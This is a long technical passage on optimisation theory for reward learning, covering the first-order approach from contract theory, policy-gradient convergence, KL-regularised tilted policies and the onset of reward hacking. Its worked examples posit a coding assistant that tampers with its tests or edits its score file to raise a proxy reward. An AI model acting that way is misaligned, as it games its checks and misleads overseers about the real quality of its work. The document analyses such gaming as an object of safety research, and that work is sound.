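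Jewitt's single-signal condition is also hard to extend to several signals. Conlon's *Supplement to “Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach”* (2009) gives a distribution for which expected reward is concave in effort whenever the reward is a capped weighted sum of two signals, x₁ and x₂. Under the same distribution, expected reward is not concave when the reward is the lower of x₁ − 1 and x₂. Anyone who scores a model by its worst grade across several criteria therefore can't rely on a check that used only weighted sums.

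### A pass/fail reward

Suppose a learner earns 1 if its effort a plus normal noise reaches 1, and nothing otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, as before, and effort costs ka²/2. The objective is

U(a) = Φ((a − 1)/0.2) − ka²/2,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. In terms of the bonuses above, this reward puts the whole stack at a single level. Let k be 0.8 or 1.4, perhaps because the other dimensions have become more valuable.

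| k | Stationary effort | Chance of passing | Value of U | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 88% | 0.27 | −6.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.135 | 75% | −0.15 | −6.8 |

Both cases have another local maximum extremely close to zero effort, where the learner almost never passes, loses almost nothing and gets a value of about 0. The higher-effort peak is the global maximum when k = 0.8, but when k = 1.4 the value is higher near zero effort.

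The two points in the table have the same slope and nearly the same curvature, but only one is the best choice. The higher peak stops being the best choice when k passes about 1.17 but remains a local maximum until k reaches about 2.04. Between those values, it satisfies the first-order condition and passes the curvature test, even though a learner free to choose would abandon that effort level. One comparison with zero effort is enough to identify the best choice here, because we know the formula and can see that there are only two peaks.

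More noise would remove the false peak. The slope of the passing probability increases at a rate of at most about 0.242 divided by the square of the noise, so U is concave everywhere if k is at least that large. With noise of 0.2, this requires k ≥ 6.05, far above either value in the table. With noise of 1, it requires only k ≥ 0.242, which both values satisfy. But the noise that makes the first-order condition reliable also makes the test worth little effort, so the single stationary point for k = 1.4 is then at an effort of about 0.21.

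The first-order condition can mislead in another way when a learner divides effort between two such tests. Suppose the learner has an effort budget of 1.6, with no penalty for using it, and two independent pass/fail tests of this form. By symmetry, an even split satisfies the first-order condition, since moving a little effort from one test to the other doesn't change the expected number of passes to first order. The even split passes 0.32 tests on average, whereas putting all the effort into one test passes almost exactly one. The even split is the worst way to use the whole budget, which the curvature would reveal in this case.

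### How a better outside option helps

For a long time economists took the narrow sufficient conditions for the first-order approach as evidence that it seldom works. Azevedo and Wolff quote Kadan, Reny and Swinkels, who wrote in 2017 that such conditions are "typically quite demanding". They also quote Conlon, who expected the approach itself to fail when pay schedules are not concave, as with managers' stock options. Azevedo and Wolff ask a different question in their own paper, revised in September 2026, and so reach a much more favourable conclusion.

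Azevedo and Wolff fix the intended effort and look for the cheapest schedule of non-negative pay that induces it. They prove that the first-order approach finds this schedule at every sufficiently high reservation utility for which the simplified problem has a solution. The result requires the employee to be at least moderately risk-averse and the cost of effort to be strictly convex. It also requires the distribution of outcomes to have a large enough "safe" region of bad results, meaning results that are strong evidence of low effort and whose probability density is convex in effort. The required size depends on the other quantities in the problem.

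The mechanism is clearest with logarithmic utility and normal noise, where the best schedule pays nothing up to some outcome and then rises linearly. When the reservation utility is low, pay starts to rise close to the intended outcome. An employee who gives up almost certainly earns nothing but avoids all the disutility of effort, much as the pass/fail learner does.

As the outside option improves, the employer has to pay more for typical results. If the kink stayed where it was, the gap between typical pay and zero would grow until the incentive to work harder exceeded the marginal cost of effort, and the intended effort would no longer be a stationary point. The employer must therefore start paying at lower and lower outcomes, which moves the kink into the safe region.

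To see why this restores concavity, let v̄ be the utility from an outcome that is no evidence either way, where ℓ(y) = 0. Because total probability is always 1, the second derivative of f with respect to effort, f_aa, integrates to zero, and subtracting v̄ changes nothing:

U″(a) = ∫ [v(y) − v̄] f_aa(y|a) dy − c″(a).

In the safe region, v(y) is at most v̄ and f_aa is non-negative, so the integral over this region can only lower the curvature. Outside it, risk aversion shrinks the differences in utility as pay rises, until the curvature of the cost exceeds any remaining positive curvature.

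In the paper's leading example, effort is on the order of $100,000, the noise has a standard deviation of $50,000, and the employee starts with $50,000. The reservation wage is the guaranteed payment the employee would value as much as the outside option. The first-order approach fails at a reservation wage of −$1,000 and works at every positive wage shown, up to $50,000.

Azevedo and Wolff then computed 25 specifications using eight families of distributions, varying risk aversion, noise, initial wealth and the cost of effort. Leaving aside the Student-t distribution, the approach was valid at every reservation wage above a threshold. That threshold was at most slightly higher than what the employee would get from an employer who could ignore the outside option. Some of these specifications did not meet the theorem's numerical requirements, so the proven conditions are stricter than necessary.

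The exceptions came from the Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails. Azevedo and Wolff included it as an adversarial case, and failures were common. With fat tails, a disastrous outcome is more likely to be bad luck, so it is weak evidence about effort. In one of their examples, a shortfall of about $21,000 is the strongest evidence of low effort, and much larger shortfalls are weaker evidence. The likelihood ratio property fails, and no safe region exists.

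These results don't contradict the older literature, which looked for conditions that would work at every reservation utility. Even in the example with logarithmic utility and normal noise, the approach fails when the reservation utility is low enough, so any such condition has to exclude that example. The numerical evidence is encouraging but limited to parameters that Azevedo and Wolff chose, and the theorem doesn't let us tell in advance whether a realistic outside option is good enough. They fix the intended effort because, if the employer may choose it, a very good outside option can push it down to the lowest possible level, where the approach is trivially valid.

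### From contracts to reward models

The integration by parts in Rogerson's argument carries over most directly to trained models, because it applies to any reward that increases with the outcome, even if nobody designed that reward optimally. Rogerson's argument uses the likelihood ratio property to show that an unknown pay schedule is increasing, so an analyst who can inspect the reward doesn't need that property. The analyst still has to check that the reward rises with the measured outcome and that the chance of reaching each rewarded level has diminishing returns in effort.

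Azevedo and Wolff's theorem applies much less well to trained models. In the theorem, the kink moves because the employer redesigns the pay schedule each time the outside option improves. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements or write a test suite, and neither procedure adjusts the reward to stop the learner from putting no effort into a dimension.

A model also has no outside option that its designer must match. Adding a constant to every reward does not imitate a better one, because it raises the value of giving up as much as the value of effort. In the pass/fail example with k = 1.4, an extra 0.5 for every outcome raises the higher-effort peak from −0.15 to 0.35 and the value of giving up from 0 to 0.5, so giving up is still better by 0.15.

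Risk aversion is also missing when training maximises expected reward, since a guaranteed reward of 0.5 is worth the same as an even chance of 1. Azevedo and Wolff report simple counterexamples with risk-neutral agents, even when the distribution of outcomes satisfies their conditions. Risk aversion would not help with a pass/fail reward anyway, because there are only two possible rewards. Any utility function would only change the value of passing relative to the cost of effort, which is equivalent to changing k.

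A designer can still move the kink directly. With k = 1.4 and the same noise, the reward can stay at zero until the outcome reaches some starting level, then rise in a straight line. Each row below uses a slope that makes an effort of 1.135 a stationary point.

| Reward starts at | Value at effort 1.135 | Value at or near zero effort | Is 1.135 the best effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.34 | 0.00 | no |
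| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.00 | yes |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.13 | yes |

Partial credit for poor results gives the learner something to lose by giving up. An employer who offered it would have to pay wages for poor results, whereas a designer can award reward points for free. The prediction in the last row is right even though the objective is still not concave near zero effort. The calculation assumes that partial credit measures real progress at every level, but a designer may have chosen a pass mark because partial credit doesn't.

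The theorem covers a single kind of effort, but a model divides its effort among many. Kirkegaard gives conditions under which the first-order approach remains valid when tasks are added, provided that each task produces its own independent signals and the tasks affect each other only through the cost of effort. Wang and Huang's agent comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because its dimensions interact only through a shared budget. A single overall score with a pass mark does not, because progress on one dimension then changes the value of progress on another. With such a score, an analyst has to check the curvature for every way of moving effort between dimensions, at every possible division of effort.

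All these results also assume that the learner picks the best level of effort overall. If a policy instead improves the pass/fail objective in small steps from an effort of 1.2, with k = 1.4, the first-order condition correctly predicts that the policy stops at 1.135, even though giving up would score higher on that objective.

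## Checking a stationary point when a policy is trained by gradient ascent

The pass/fail learner stops at an effort of 1.135 because a single number describes its whole behaviour, so it can reach zero effort only by passing through worse levels. A policy that gives every possible action its own probability can avoid those levels by keeping an effort of 1.135 in 99% of its attempts and choosing zero effort in the other 1%. With k = 1.4, zero effort is worth about 0 and an effort of 1.135 is worth −0.15, so this small change raises expected reward by 0.0015. An effort of 1.135 is therefore no longer a local maximum, even though the value of each effort level is unchanged.

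This is why gradient ascent on a proxy reward can reach the global maximum even when the objective is not concave in the policy's parameters. The proofs assume a policy with a free parameter for every choice and good coverage of the task, and reaching the maximum sometimes takes an enormous number of steps.

### Occupancy measures

In a task with several steps, the quantities to mix are the visit counts, whose formal name is the policy's *occupancy measure*. For a state s and an action a, it is

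d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …],

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. Expected discounted reward is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a), divided by 1 − γ, which is linear in d.

The possible occupancy measures also form a convex set, because the only constraints are that no entry is negative and that visits to each state match arrivals there. The average of two possible occupancy measures is therefore possible too, and its reward is the average of theirs. Every local maximum of a linear objective on a convex set is also a global maximum.

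In the earlier task, a policy gets a reward of 1 if it takes the right action at both of two successive steps, with probabilities p and q. If a wrong first action ends the attempt, averaging the visit counts of the worst policy (p = q = 0) and the best (p = q = 1) gives a policy that reaches the second step half the time and always acts correctly there. This policy has p = 1/2 and q = 1, so its expected reward is 1/2, twice the 1/4 that comes from averaging the action probabilities.

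The worst policy is still a stationary point in p and q. Moving 1% along the mixture requires p = 0.01 and q = 1, so q has to jump from 0 to 1. Small parameter changes reach only policies such as p = q = 0.01, which earns 0.0001. But if training starts half its attempts at the second step, expected reward becomes q(1 + p)/2. Its slope in q at the worst policy is 1/2, so gradient ascent learns the second action, then the first.

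### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers who train language models usually penalise movement away from the *reference policy* π_ref, the model before this training. For one prompt, we can treat each whole response y as a single action. The objective is then

F(π) = (average of R(y) over responses from π) − (1/β) KL(π‖π_ref).

R is the proxy reward, and a larger β means more optimisation pressure. The *KL divergence* KL(π‖π_ref) measures how far the distribution π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

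The solution is the *tilted policy*, which reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) e^(βR(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives R(y) = (1/β)[log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective gives

F(π) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π_β).

KL divergence is strictly convex in π, so F is strictly concave in the output probabilities and the tilted policy is its only maximum. For any other policy, F is lower by exactly that policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy, divided by β. This does not establish whether the true reward also rises along the path of tilted policies.

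Mei and colleagues study the special case where the reference policy is uniform, so the penalty simply favours randomness. They note that the objective is still not concave in the logits.

The formula also gives an analyst a direct test. At the maximum, for any two responses y and y′,

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)) = β[R(y) − R(y′)].

The analyst can compute all of these quantities for any text, including text the model would almost never produce. A large mismatch shows that training has not reached the maximum of its objective.

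### Gradient domination

*Gradient domination* is an inequality that bounds a policy's shortfall from the best possible reward by some measure of its gradient. If we know the constant in the inequality, a small enough gradient guarantees that the policy is nearly optimal.

Agarwal and colleagues prove such an inequality for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities. The proof uses the *advantage* of an action in a state, which is the gain from taking that action once and then returning to the current policy. A policy's total shortfall equals the average of these advantages over the states and actions of the optimal policy, divided by 1 − γ. If a better policy exists, however different from the current one, the shortfall is positive, so at least one advantage must be positive. Slightly increasing that action's probability then raises reward if the current policy visits the state.

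The gradient weights each advantage by how often the current policy visits the state, which is how coverage enters the inequality:

shortfall ≤ C/(1 − γ) × G.

G is the largest gain the gradient predicts from moving to any other policy. C, the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to the probability that training starts there. If the optimal policy visits a state where training never starts, C is infinite and the inequality gives no information.

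Even when C is finite, the guarantees can be weak. For ten states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a uniform start, the theorem guarantees a policy within 0.1 of the best only after roughly 23 trillion steps. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows that a polynomial guarantee may be of little use for predicting an actual training run.

Without coverage, the gradient can be close to zero even when the policy is far from optimal. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. If the chain has about 1,000 states and the policy chooses the advancing action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient and second derivatives are at most about 10⁻¹¹⁹ in size, while the policy's value is at least 125 below the best possible. They conclude that the size of the gradient alone cannot show that a policy is globally optimal.

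A policy that computes its probabilities from logits has a further difficulty. For a single choice, the slope of expected reward with respect to the logit of action a is

π(a) × (r(a) − J),

where J is the policy's average reward. The factor π(a) makes the slope small for any improbable action, however good. Mei and colleagues prove that the length of the gradient is at least π(a*) times the shortfall, where a* is the best action, so the shortfall is at most the gradient's length divided by π(a*). In their example with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, this gives 0.024/0.02 = 1.2, compared with an actual shortfall of 0.98. The bound works, but it requires the probability of the best action, and an analyst who knew the best action could simply compare its reward with the average.

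For tasks with many states, the version in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) takes the smallest probability that the policy gives to the best action in any state, then divides it by the square root of the number of states and by a mismatch ratio.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless prove that gradient ascent on the logits converges to the best reward. Their theorem requires exact gradients, small steps, a separate logit for every action in every state, and a positive probability of starting in every state. Mei and colleagues show that, for a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall after t steps is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If c is 10⁻⁶, this bound falls below 1 only after 10¹² steps.

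With a different penalty, a small gradient can guarantee that the policy is near-optimal. Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. For a single choice among K actions, with penalty strength λ, a gradient shorter than λ/(2K) guarantees an expected reward within 2λ of the maximum. With a million possible responses and λ = 0.1, the gradient would have to be shorter than 5 × 10⁻⁸, and a language model has far more than a million responses. The usual KL penalty does not provide this guarantee, because it averages over the model's own responses and so barely increases as the probability of a single rare response approaches zero.

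*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) extends the inequality to other forms of penalty, for policies regularised towards a reference policy. Its assumptions involve a positive lower bound on the reference policy's probabilities, and any such bound would be extremely small for whole responses from a language model.

### A rare response with a high reward

Suppose a policy gives probability 10⁻⁶ to a response that exploits the scoring function and earns a reward of 10. It spreads the remaining probability over many responses that each earn 1, so its average reward is almost 1. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the exploit's logit is about 10⁻⁶ × (10 − 1), or 9 × 10⁻⁶. The policy looks stationary by most numerical standards, but its average reward is about 9 below the maximum.

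With exact gradients and a step size of 1, training proceeds roughly as follows.

| Steps | Probability of the exploit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1.00001 |
| 55,600 | 0.0002% | 1.00002 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1.00009 |
| 110,000 | 0.01% | 1.0009 |
| 111,000 | 0.1% | 1.009 |
| 111,120 | 50% | 5.5 |

The escape takes about 1/(9p) steps, where p is the starting probability. The probability only doubles in the first half of that time, while the rise from 0.1% to 50% takes about 120 steps. If all the remaining probability were on one other response, the escape would take about 56,000 steps, because that response's logit would fall as fast as the exploit's rose.

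Sampled gradients behave differently because the exploit appears, on average, only once in a million responses. Until it appears, every sampled response earns a reward of 1, so a gradient estimate that subtracts the average reward is zero. With 1,000 responses per update, there is a 37% chance that the exploit has not appeared after 1,000 updates. When it does appear, its effect depends on the batch size. An update from that response alone raises the exploit's logit by 9 and its probability to about 0.8%. If the update averages it with 999 ordinary responses, the exploit's probability is multiplied by only about 1.009.

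The update rule matters just as much. The *natural policy gradient* corrects for the policy's current probabilities by adding a multiple of each action's advantage to its logit, without the factor π(a). With exact advantages and a step size of 1, it raises the exploit's probability to 0.8% after one step and 98.5% after two. In a single-choice problem, t steps of size η from the reference policy produce exactly the tilted policy with β = ηt. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method comes within ε of the best reward in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states or the mismatch coefficient. However, the calculation requires the exploit's advantage, which sampling cannot supply until the model has produced the exploit.

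A KL penalty does not help ordinary gradient ascent find the exploit. The penalty has zero slope at the reference policy, so the first step is the same with or without it. For β = 2, the only maximum gives the exploit 98.5% of the probability, but after 100,000 ordinary gradient steps the exploit would have at most about 0.001%. The log-ratio test would detect this gap, because the change in log-ratio between the exploit and an ordinary response should be 18 at the maximum and is 0 at the start.

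A good response can also become rare during training. Mei and colleagues ran gradient ascent on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to leave the neighbourhood of the second-best action. In the swapped run, the average reward is low at first, so both good actions gain, but the second-best gains faster because it is five times as probable. Its growth reduces the best action's share. By the time the average reward is near 0.9, the best action is rare and only slightly better than average.

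Delays make this much worse in longer tasks. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain-like task with at most three actions per state. Training uses exact gradients, a uniform initial policy and a uniformly chosen starting state, so the mismatch coefficient is at most the number of states. Even so, learning each main state of the chain takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 steps, the third takes at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

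The number of steps needed to reduce the average shortfall to 0.07 therefore grows faster than exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the task. Li and colleagues designed the task to be hard, so ordinary tasks may be far easier. But their result shows that a guarantee of eventual convergence, even with good coverage, does not in general imply convergence within a practical training run.

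### Where the guarantees stop

*Shared parameters.* Real networks use the same parameters in many situations, and this can create a true local optimum. Bhandari and Russo give an example with two states in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*. Staying in the left state costs 1 per step, staying in the right state costs nothing, and moving between them costs 2. The best policy is to go right and stay there whenever γ exceeds 1/2. Suppose that a single parameter θ sets the probability of choosing "right" in both states. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, the average discounted cost is

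1.05 + 1.75θ − 2.7θ².

The loss is 1.05 at θ = 0, rises to about 1.33 at θ = 0.32 and falls to 0.10 at θ = 1. Gradient descent from any θ below 0.32 moves to θ = 0 and stays there, even though the parameterisation includes the best policy, at θ = 1.

Giving each state its own parameter would remove the trap. The policy would first learn to stay in the right state, which immediately lowers the cost for attempts that start there. Moving right from the left state would then be worthwhile. With a shared parameter, any increase in θ also makes the policy leave the left state more often, before it has learned to stay in the right state.

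Bhandari and Russo prove that, under some regularity conditions, every stationary point is globally optimal if two further conditions hold. First, the set of available policies must contain the best one-step improvement on each policy in it. Second, the problem of finding that improvement must have no bad stationary points. The single-parameter policy violates the first condition, because the best one-step improvement on θ near 0 is to stay put in both states, which requires a different action in each.

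They also bound the shortfall when the first condition holds only approximately. To use that bound for a neural network, an analyst would have to show how closely the network can represent the best one-step change to its own policy. In tasks of fixed length, it is enough for the policy class to contain an optimal policy, provided each time step has its own parameters. Language models reuse their parameters for every token, so this exception doesn't cover them.

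The same example describes partial observation, where a learner cannot tell the two states apart. It must choose "right" with the same probability in both, however many parameters it has. Similarly, a coding assistant that can't tell which projects have hidden tests has to behave the same way in projects where the best actions differ.

As an example of poor exploration, Mei and colleagues consider a set of unrelated one-step problems and leave one out of training. The gradient for the omitted problem's logits is zero whatever the policy does there, and they prove that the resulting bad stationary points can attract gradient ascent. In a network with shared parameters, training on other prompts will still change behaviour on an omitted prompt, but no reward from that prompt guides the change.

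Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training language models, uses clipping to limit how far one batch of data can move the policy. Once an above-average response has become, say, 20% more likely than it was when the model produced it, it stops contributing to the gradient. The gradient measured late in an update can therefore be small even when the policy is far from any stationary point of expected reward. Measuring the gradient on fresh responses from the current policy avoids this, because clipping has not yet removed any of them.

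### Whether trained policies maximise reward

The analysis so far concerns where training takes a policy. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner disputes the common further assumption that the trained model chooses whatever would earn the most reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. A model can score well on every training task without being a reward optimizer.

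Turner's argument starts from the update rule, under which a reward makes the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen computations such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later learns that pressing the button would produce a reward, training has not strengthened any tendency to act on that knowledge. This matches the formula π(a)(r(a) − J), in which the slope is zero for any action the policy never tries, however large its reward.

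Turner argues that convergence theorems, which show that training reaches a reward-maximising policy, don't refute this because their conditions don't hold for real systems. The conditions require an AI to try every action at least once, and an AI that did so would soon destroy itself. The results above support the point about conditions, but they concern what a policy does, not what it aims at.

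Another objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce models that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that primarily pursue fitness. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the red door in the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues. This reply shows that selection does not determine which objective a model acquires, but not that reward is an unlikely objective.

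Critics have also pointed to systems that plan explicitly for reward, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. In 2023 Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which train a policy without giving it an explicit model of its environment. Model-free training can still produce planning, as it did in the Sokoban network that searches among future moves.

Turner's original argument about the robot relied on the robot not reasoning about how to satisfy a grader at the start of training. Language models are a harder case because they learn about tests, graders and rewards from their pretraining text, so they may reason this way before reinforcement learning begins. Training can then strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to a higher score. Turner accepted this in a 2025 note and called the question empirical.

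Reasoning about the grader also affects how quickly ordinary training finds an exploit. If it raises the exploit's initial probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, escape with exact gradients takes about 12 steps instead of 110,000. This holds whether or not the model values reward for its own sake.

*Two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* points out that optimisation in action continues after training, when optimisation during learning has ended. Evidence about how a deployed model chooses therefore has to come from its behaviour or its internal computations.

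### Using a maximiser's first-order condition

For a single choice without a penalty, all the responses that a reward-maximising policy uses earn the same reward, and no unused response earns more. A zero gradient in the logits establishes only the first condition, because each component, π(a)(r(a) − J), is zero when r(a) equals the average reward J and also when π(a) is zero. To check the second condition, an analyst has to score responses that the model rarely or never produces.

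Wang and Huang's condition, that the last unit of effort adds the same reward on every dimension of quality, has the same limitation. Training pushes a model towards that balance only among the divisions of effort that regularly appear in its responses. If a coding assistant's programs vary in readability but almost never include a security review, the condition may accurately describe the balance between readability and correctness but be wrong about security. The analyst can prompt the model to include a review and score the results. A higher score would show that the model is not at the maximum, even if its measured gradient is close to zero. If training used a KL penalty, the log-ratio test is the better comparison, because a response can receive more reward than average and still have the right probability.

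None of these checks assume that the model's goal is reward, so an analyst can apply first-order conditions to a trained policy without settling the dispute over Turner's essay. But predictions about new situations depend on how that dispute is resolved. For example, a coding assistant that has learned to raise its recorded score has a reason to edit the file containing the score if it gains permission, while one that has learned to write correct programs does not.

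## Predicting true reward from its initial slope

Weakening the KL penalty moves the tilted policy along a path of increasing pressure β. Expected proxy reward never falls along this path, but expected true reward may rise or collapse. An analyst who can run only a little optimisation sees only the start of the path.

### The slope as a covariance

Let T(y) be the true reward of response y, and let E_β stand for the average over responses from the tilted policy π_β. A small increase in β changes the probability of y at the rate

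π_β(y) × (R(y) − E_β[R]),

so responses that score above the policy's current average on the proxy gain probability and the others lose it. Multiplying by T(y) and adding over all responses gives the slope of expected true reward:

E_β[TR] − E_β[T] × E_β[R] = Cov_β(T, R).

The slope of the true reward T is the covariance of T and the proxy reward R among the responses the policy produces at that pressure. Replacing T with R gives the slope of the proxy, which is the variance of R and therefore never negative. Dividing the first slope by the second gives the true reward gained per unit of proxy reward. This equals the slope of an ordinary regression of T on R over the current policy's responses.

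As β increases, KL divergence from the reference policy grows at a rate of β times the variance of R. This rate is zero at the start, where β is zero. A plot of true reward against KL therefore starts very steep and flattens later even when the covariance is constant, so the flattening alone is not an early sign of trouble.

At β = 0 the covariance describes only the reference policy's own responses, each counted as often as it occurs now.

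### Three responses

Suppose a coding assistant produces a broken program with probability 0.5, a working program with probability 0.499, and a program that tampers with its tests with probability 0.001. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −5.

| Pressure β | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | Covariance | Share of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.24 | 0.1% |
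| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | +0.06 | 1.1% |
| 1.13 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.36 | −0.90 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1.84 | −1.64 | −2.97 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.96 | −4.87 | −0.26 | 98% |

At the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.88, so most people would call the proxy good. Extrapolating linearly from the initial slope predicts a true reward of 1.20 at β = 3, which is higher than the true reward of any response. The true reward is actually −1.64 at β = 3 and tends to −5 as β grows.

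Tampering contributes only −0.014 to the initial covariance. If its true reward were +5 instead of −5, the initial covariance would rise only from 0.24 to 0.26, but the path would end at +5 rather than −5. Measuring the slope more precisely would hardly help predict the endpoint, because the slope is almost the same in both cases.

The reference policy does contain enough information to predict the whole curve, since

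E_β[T] = E_ref[T e^(βR)] / E_ref[e^(βR)].

An analyst can score a sample of reference responses on both rewards and reweight it to forecast true reward at any β. But at β = 3, each case of tampering gets about 8,100 times the weight of a broken program. If a sample of 1,000 responses contains no tampering, the forecast is about 0.95. With one case, the forecast is −1.64, and with two it is about −2.7.

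The optimisation method also matters. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. For the same assistant, its expected true reward is 6 × 0.999ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ − 5, which peaks at 0.95 with n = 7 and falls below its starting value at n = 89. Best-of-7 has a KL divergence of 0.65 from the reference policy, close to the 0.61 of the tilted policy at β = 2, but the tilted policy has a true reward of only 0.36. The tilted policy gets slightly more proxy reward, 1.07 against 1.01, by tampering more often. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so lowering the proxy reward for tampering from 3 to 1.01 would not change its behaviour.

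### When the slope keeps its sign

Let m(r) be the average true reward of the reference policy's responses with proxy score r. Tilting and best-of-n reweight responses by proxy score alone, so they change how often each score occurs but not m. Suppose m never falls as r rises. Two nondecreasing functions of r cannot have a negative covariance, so the covariance between proxy and true reward is never negative, and more pressure never lowers expected true reward.

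The initial slope also predicts the size of the change only if the covariance stays constant. This happens when the two rewards are jointly normal among the reference policy's responses. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are both normal with a variance of 1. The covariance is then 1 at every pressure, so expected true reward rises by exactly β. Half of every expected gain on the proxy is error, but expected true reward never falls.

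In the three-response example, m rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to −5. An analyst can look for such a reversal by grouping responses by proxy score and averaging the true reward in each group. The highest-scoring groups determine the outcome at high pressure, but they contain the fewest responses.

### Why no proxy is safe in every direction

A positive covariance covers only one direction of change. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem on hackable rewards by showing that other directions always exist. Their simplest argument applies to policies whose choices may depend on the full history. Suppose that neither reward is constant and that no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Then some policy is best on both rewards, and another is worst on both. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ, and the worst otherwise, improves steadily on both rewards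 as λ rises.

Any other policy has the same proxy reward as this mixture at some λ₁ and the same true reward at some λ₂. If λ₁ and λ₂ differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So λ₁ and λ₂ are equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues show that, for policies that depend only on the current state, the true and proxy rewards are both linear in the visit counts. Unless the two linear functions increase in the same direction, some small change in the counts raises one and lowers the other. This also holds among policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, because the counts can still change slightly in every direction. But with a finite set of policies, such as ten finished models, every true reward has a non-constant proxy that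 ranks the policies differently without reversing any preference.

In the three-response example, a small change to the reference policy can raise proxy reward while lowering true reward. Moving 0.01 of probability away from working programs, with 0.006 going to broken ones and 0.004 to tampering, raises expected proxy reward by 0.002 and lowers expected true reward by 0.03. Tilting does not change the policy in this direction at first, but a network whose parameters link several behaviours might.

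The slope under a gradient step is the dot product of the two rewards' gradients, which can differ from the covariance. If each response has its own logit, the dot product multiplies each response's term in the covariance by that response's probability. This shrinks the contribution of tampering from −0.014 to about −0.00001, so tampering is even harder to detect from the first steps of ordinary training than from the covariance.

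### The claim that true reward has at most one extremum

If the curve of true reward could turn only once, an analyst could raise the pressure until true reward started to fall and stop there. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that the curve turns at most once for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's responses. The percentile of the response chosen by best-of-n then has density nuⁿ⁻¹.

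For a family of densities p_θ, the slope of expected true reward is the average of T × ψ, where T is the true reward and ψ is the rate at which log p_θ changes with θ. Since ψ averages to zero, the slope is again a covariance, here between T and ψ. For tilting, ψ is the proxy reward minus its average. For best-of-n, ψ is 1/n + ln u, where u is the proxy percentile, so the initial slope is the covariance of true reward with ln u.

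Their Theorem 1 assumes that the family has a strict form of the monotone likelihood ratio property in the proxy score, and that ψ increases with that score. It concludes that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward is either monotone in θ or has exactly one interior extremum. Khalaf and colleagues derive four possible regimes from this:

- monotonic improvement
- reward hacking, in which true reward rises and then falls
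- "reward grokking", in which it falls and then rises
- immediate decline

The theorem is false as stated. Let the proxy scores x have a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. Tilting by θ turns this into a normal distribution with mean θ, which meets both conditions, since ψ is x − θ. Let the true reward be 1 + sin x, which lies between 0 and 2. Its expected value is

1 + e^(−1/2) sin θ ≈ 1 + 0.61 sin θ.

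True reward rises to 1.61 at θ = 1.57, falls to 0.39 at θ = 4.71, returns to 1.61 at θ = 7.85, and keeps oscillating as θ increases.

The claim can also fail for best-of-n, even with a true reward less artificial than a sine wave. Suppose the true reward is 0 in the lower half of proxy scores, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from the 90th to the 99th, and 1 in the top percentile. A test suite could produce this pattern if hard-coded answers usually score better than ordinary programs, but only excellent programs reach the top. The expected true reward is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

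| n | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

The best policy is at the far end of the curve, but an analyst who stopped at n = 25 would see a typical case of reward hacking and recommend n = 3.

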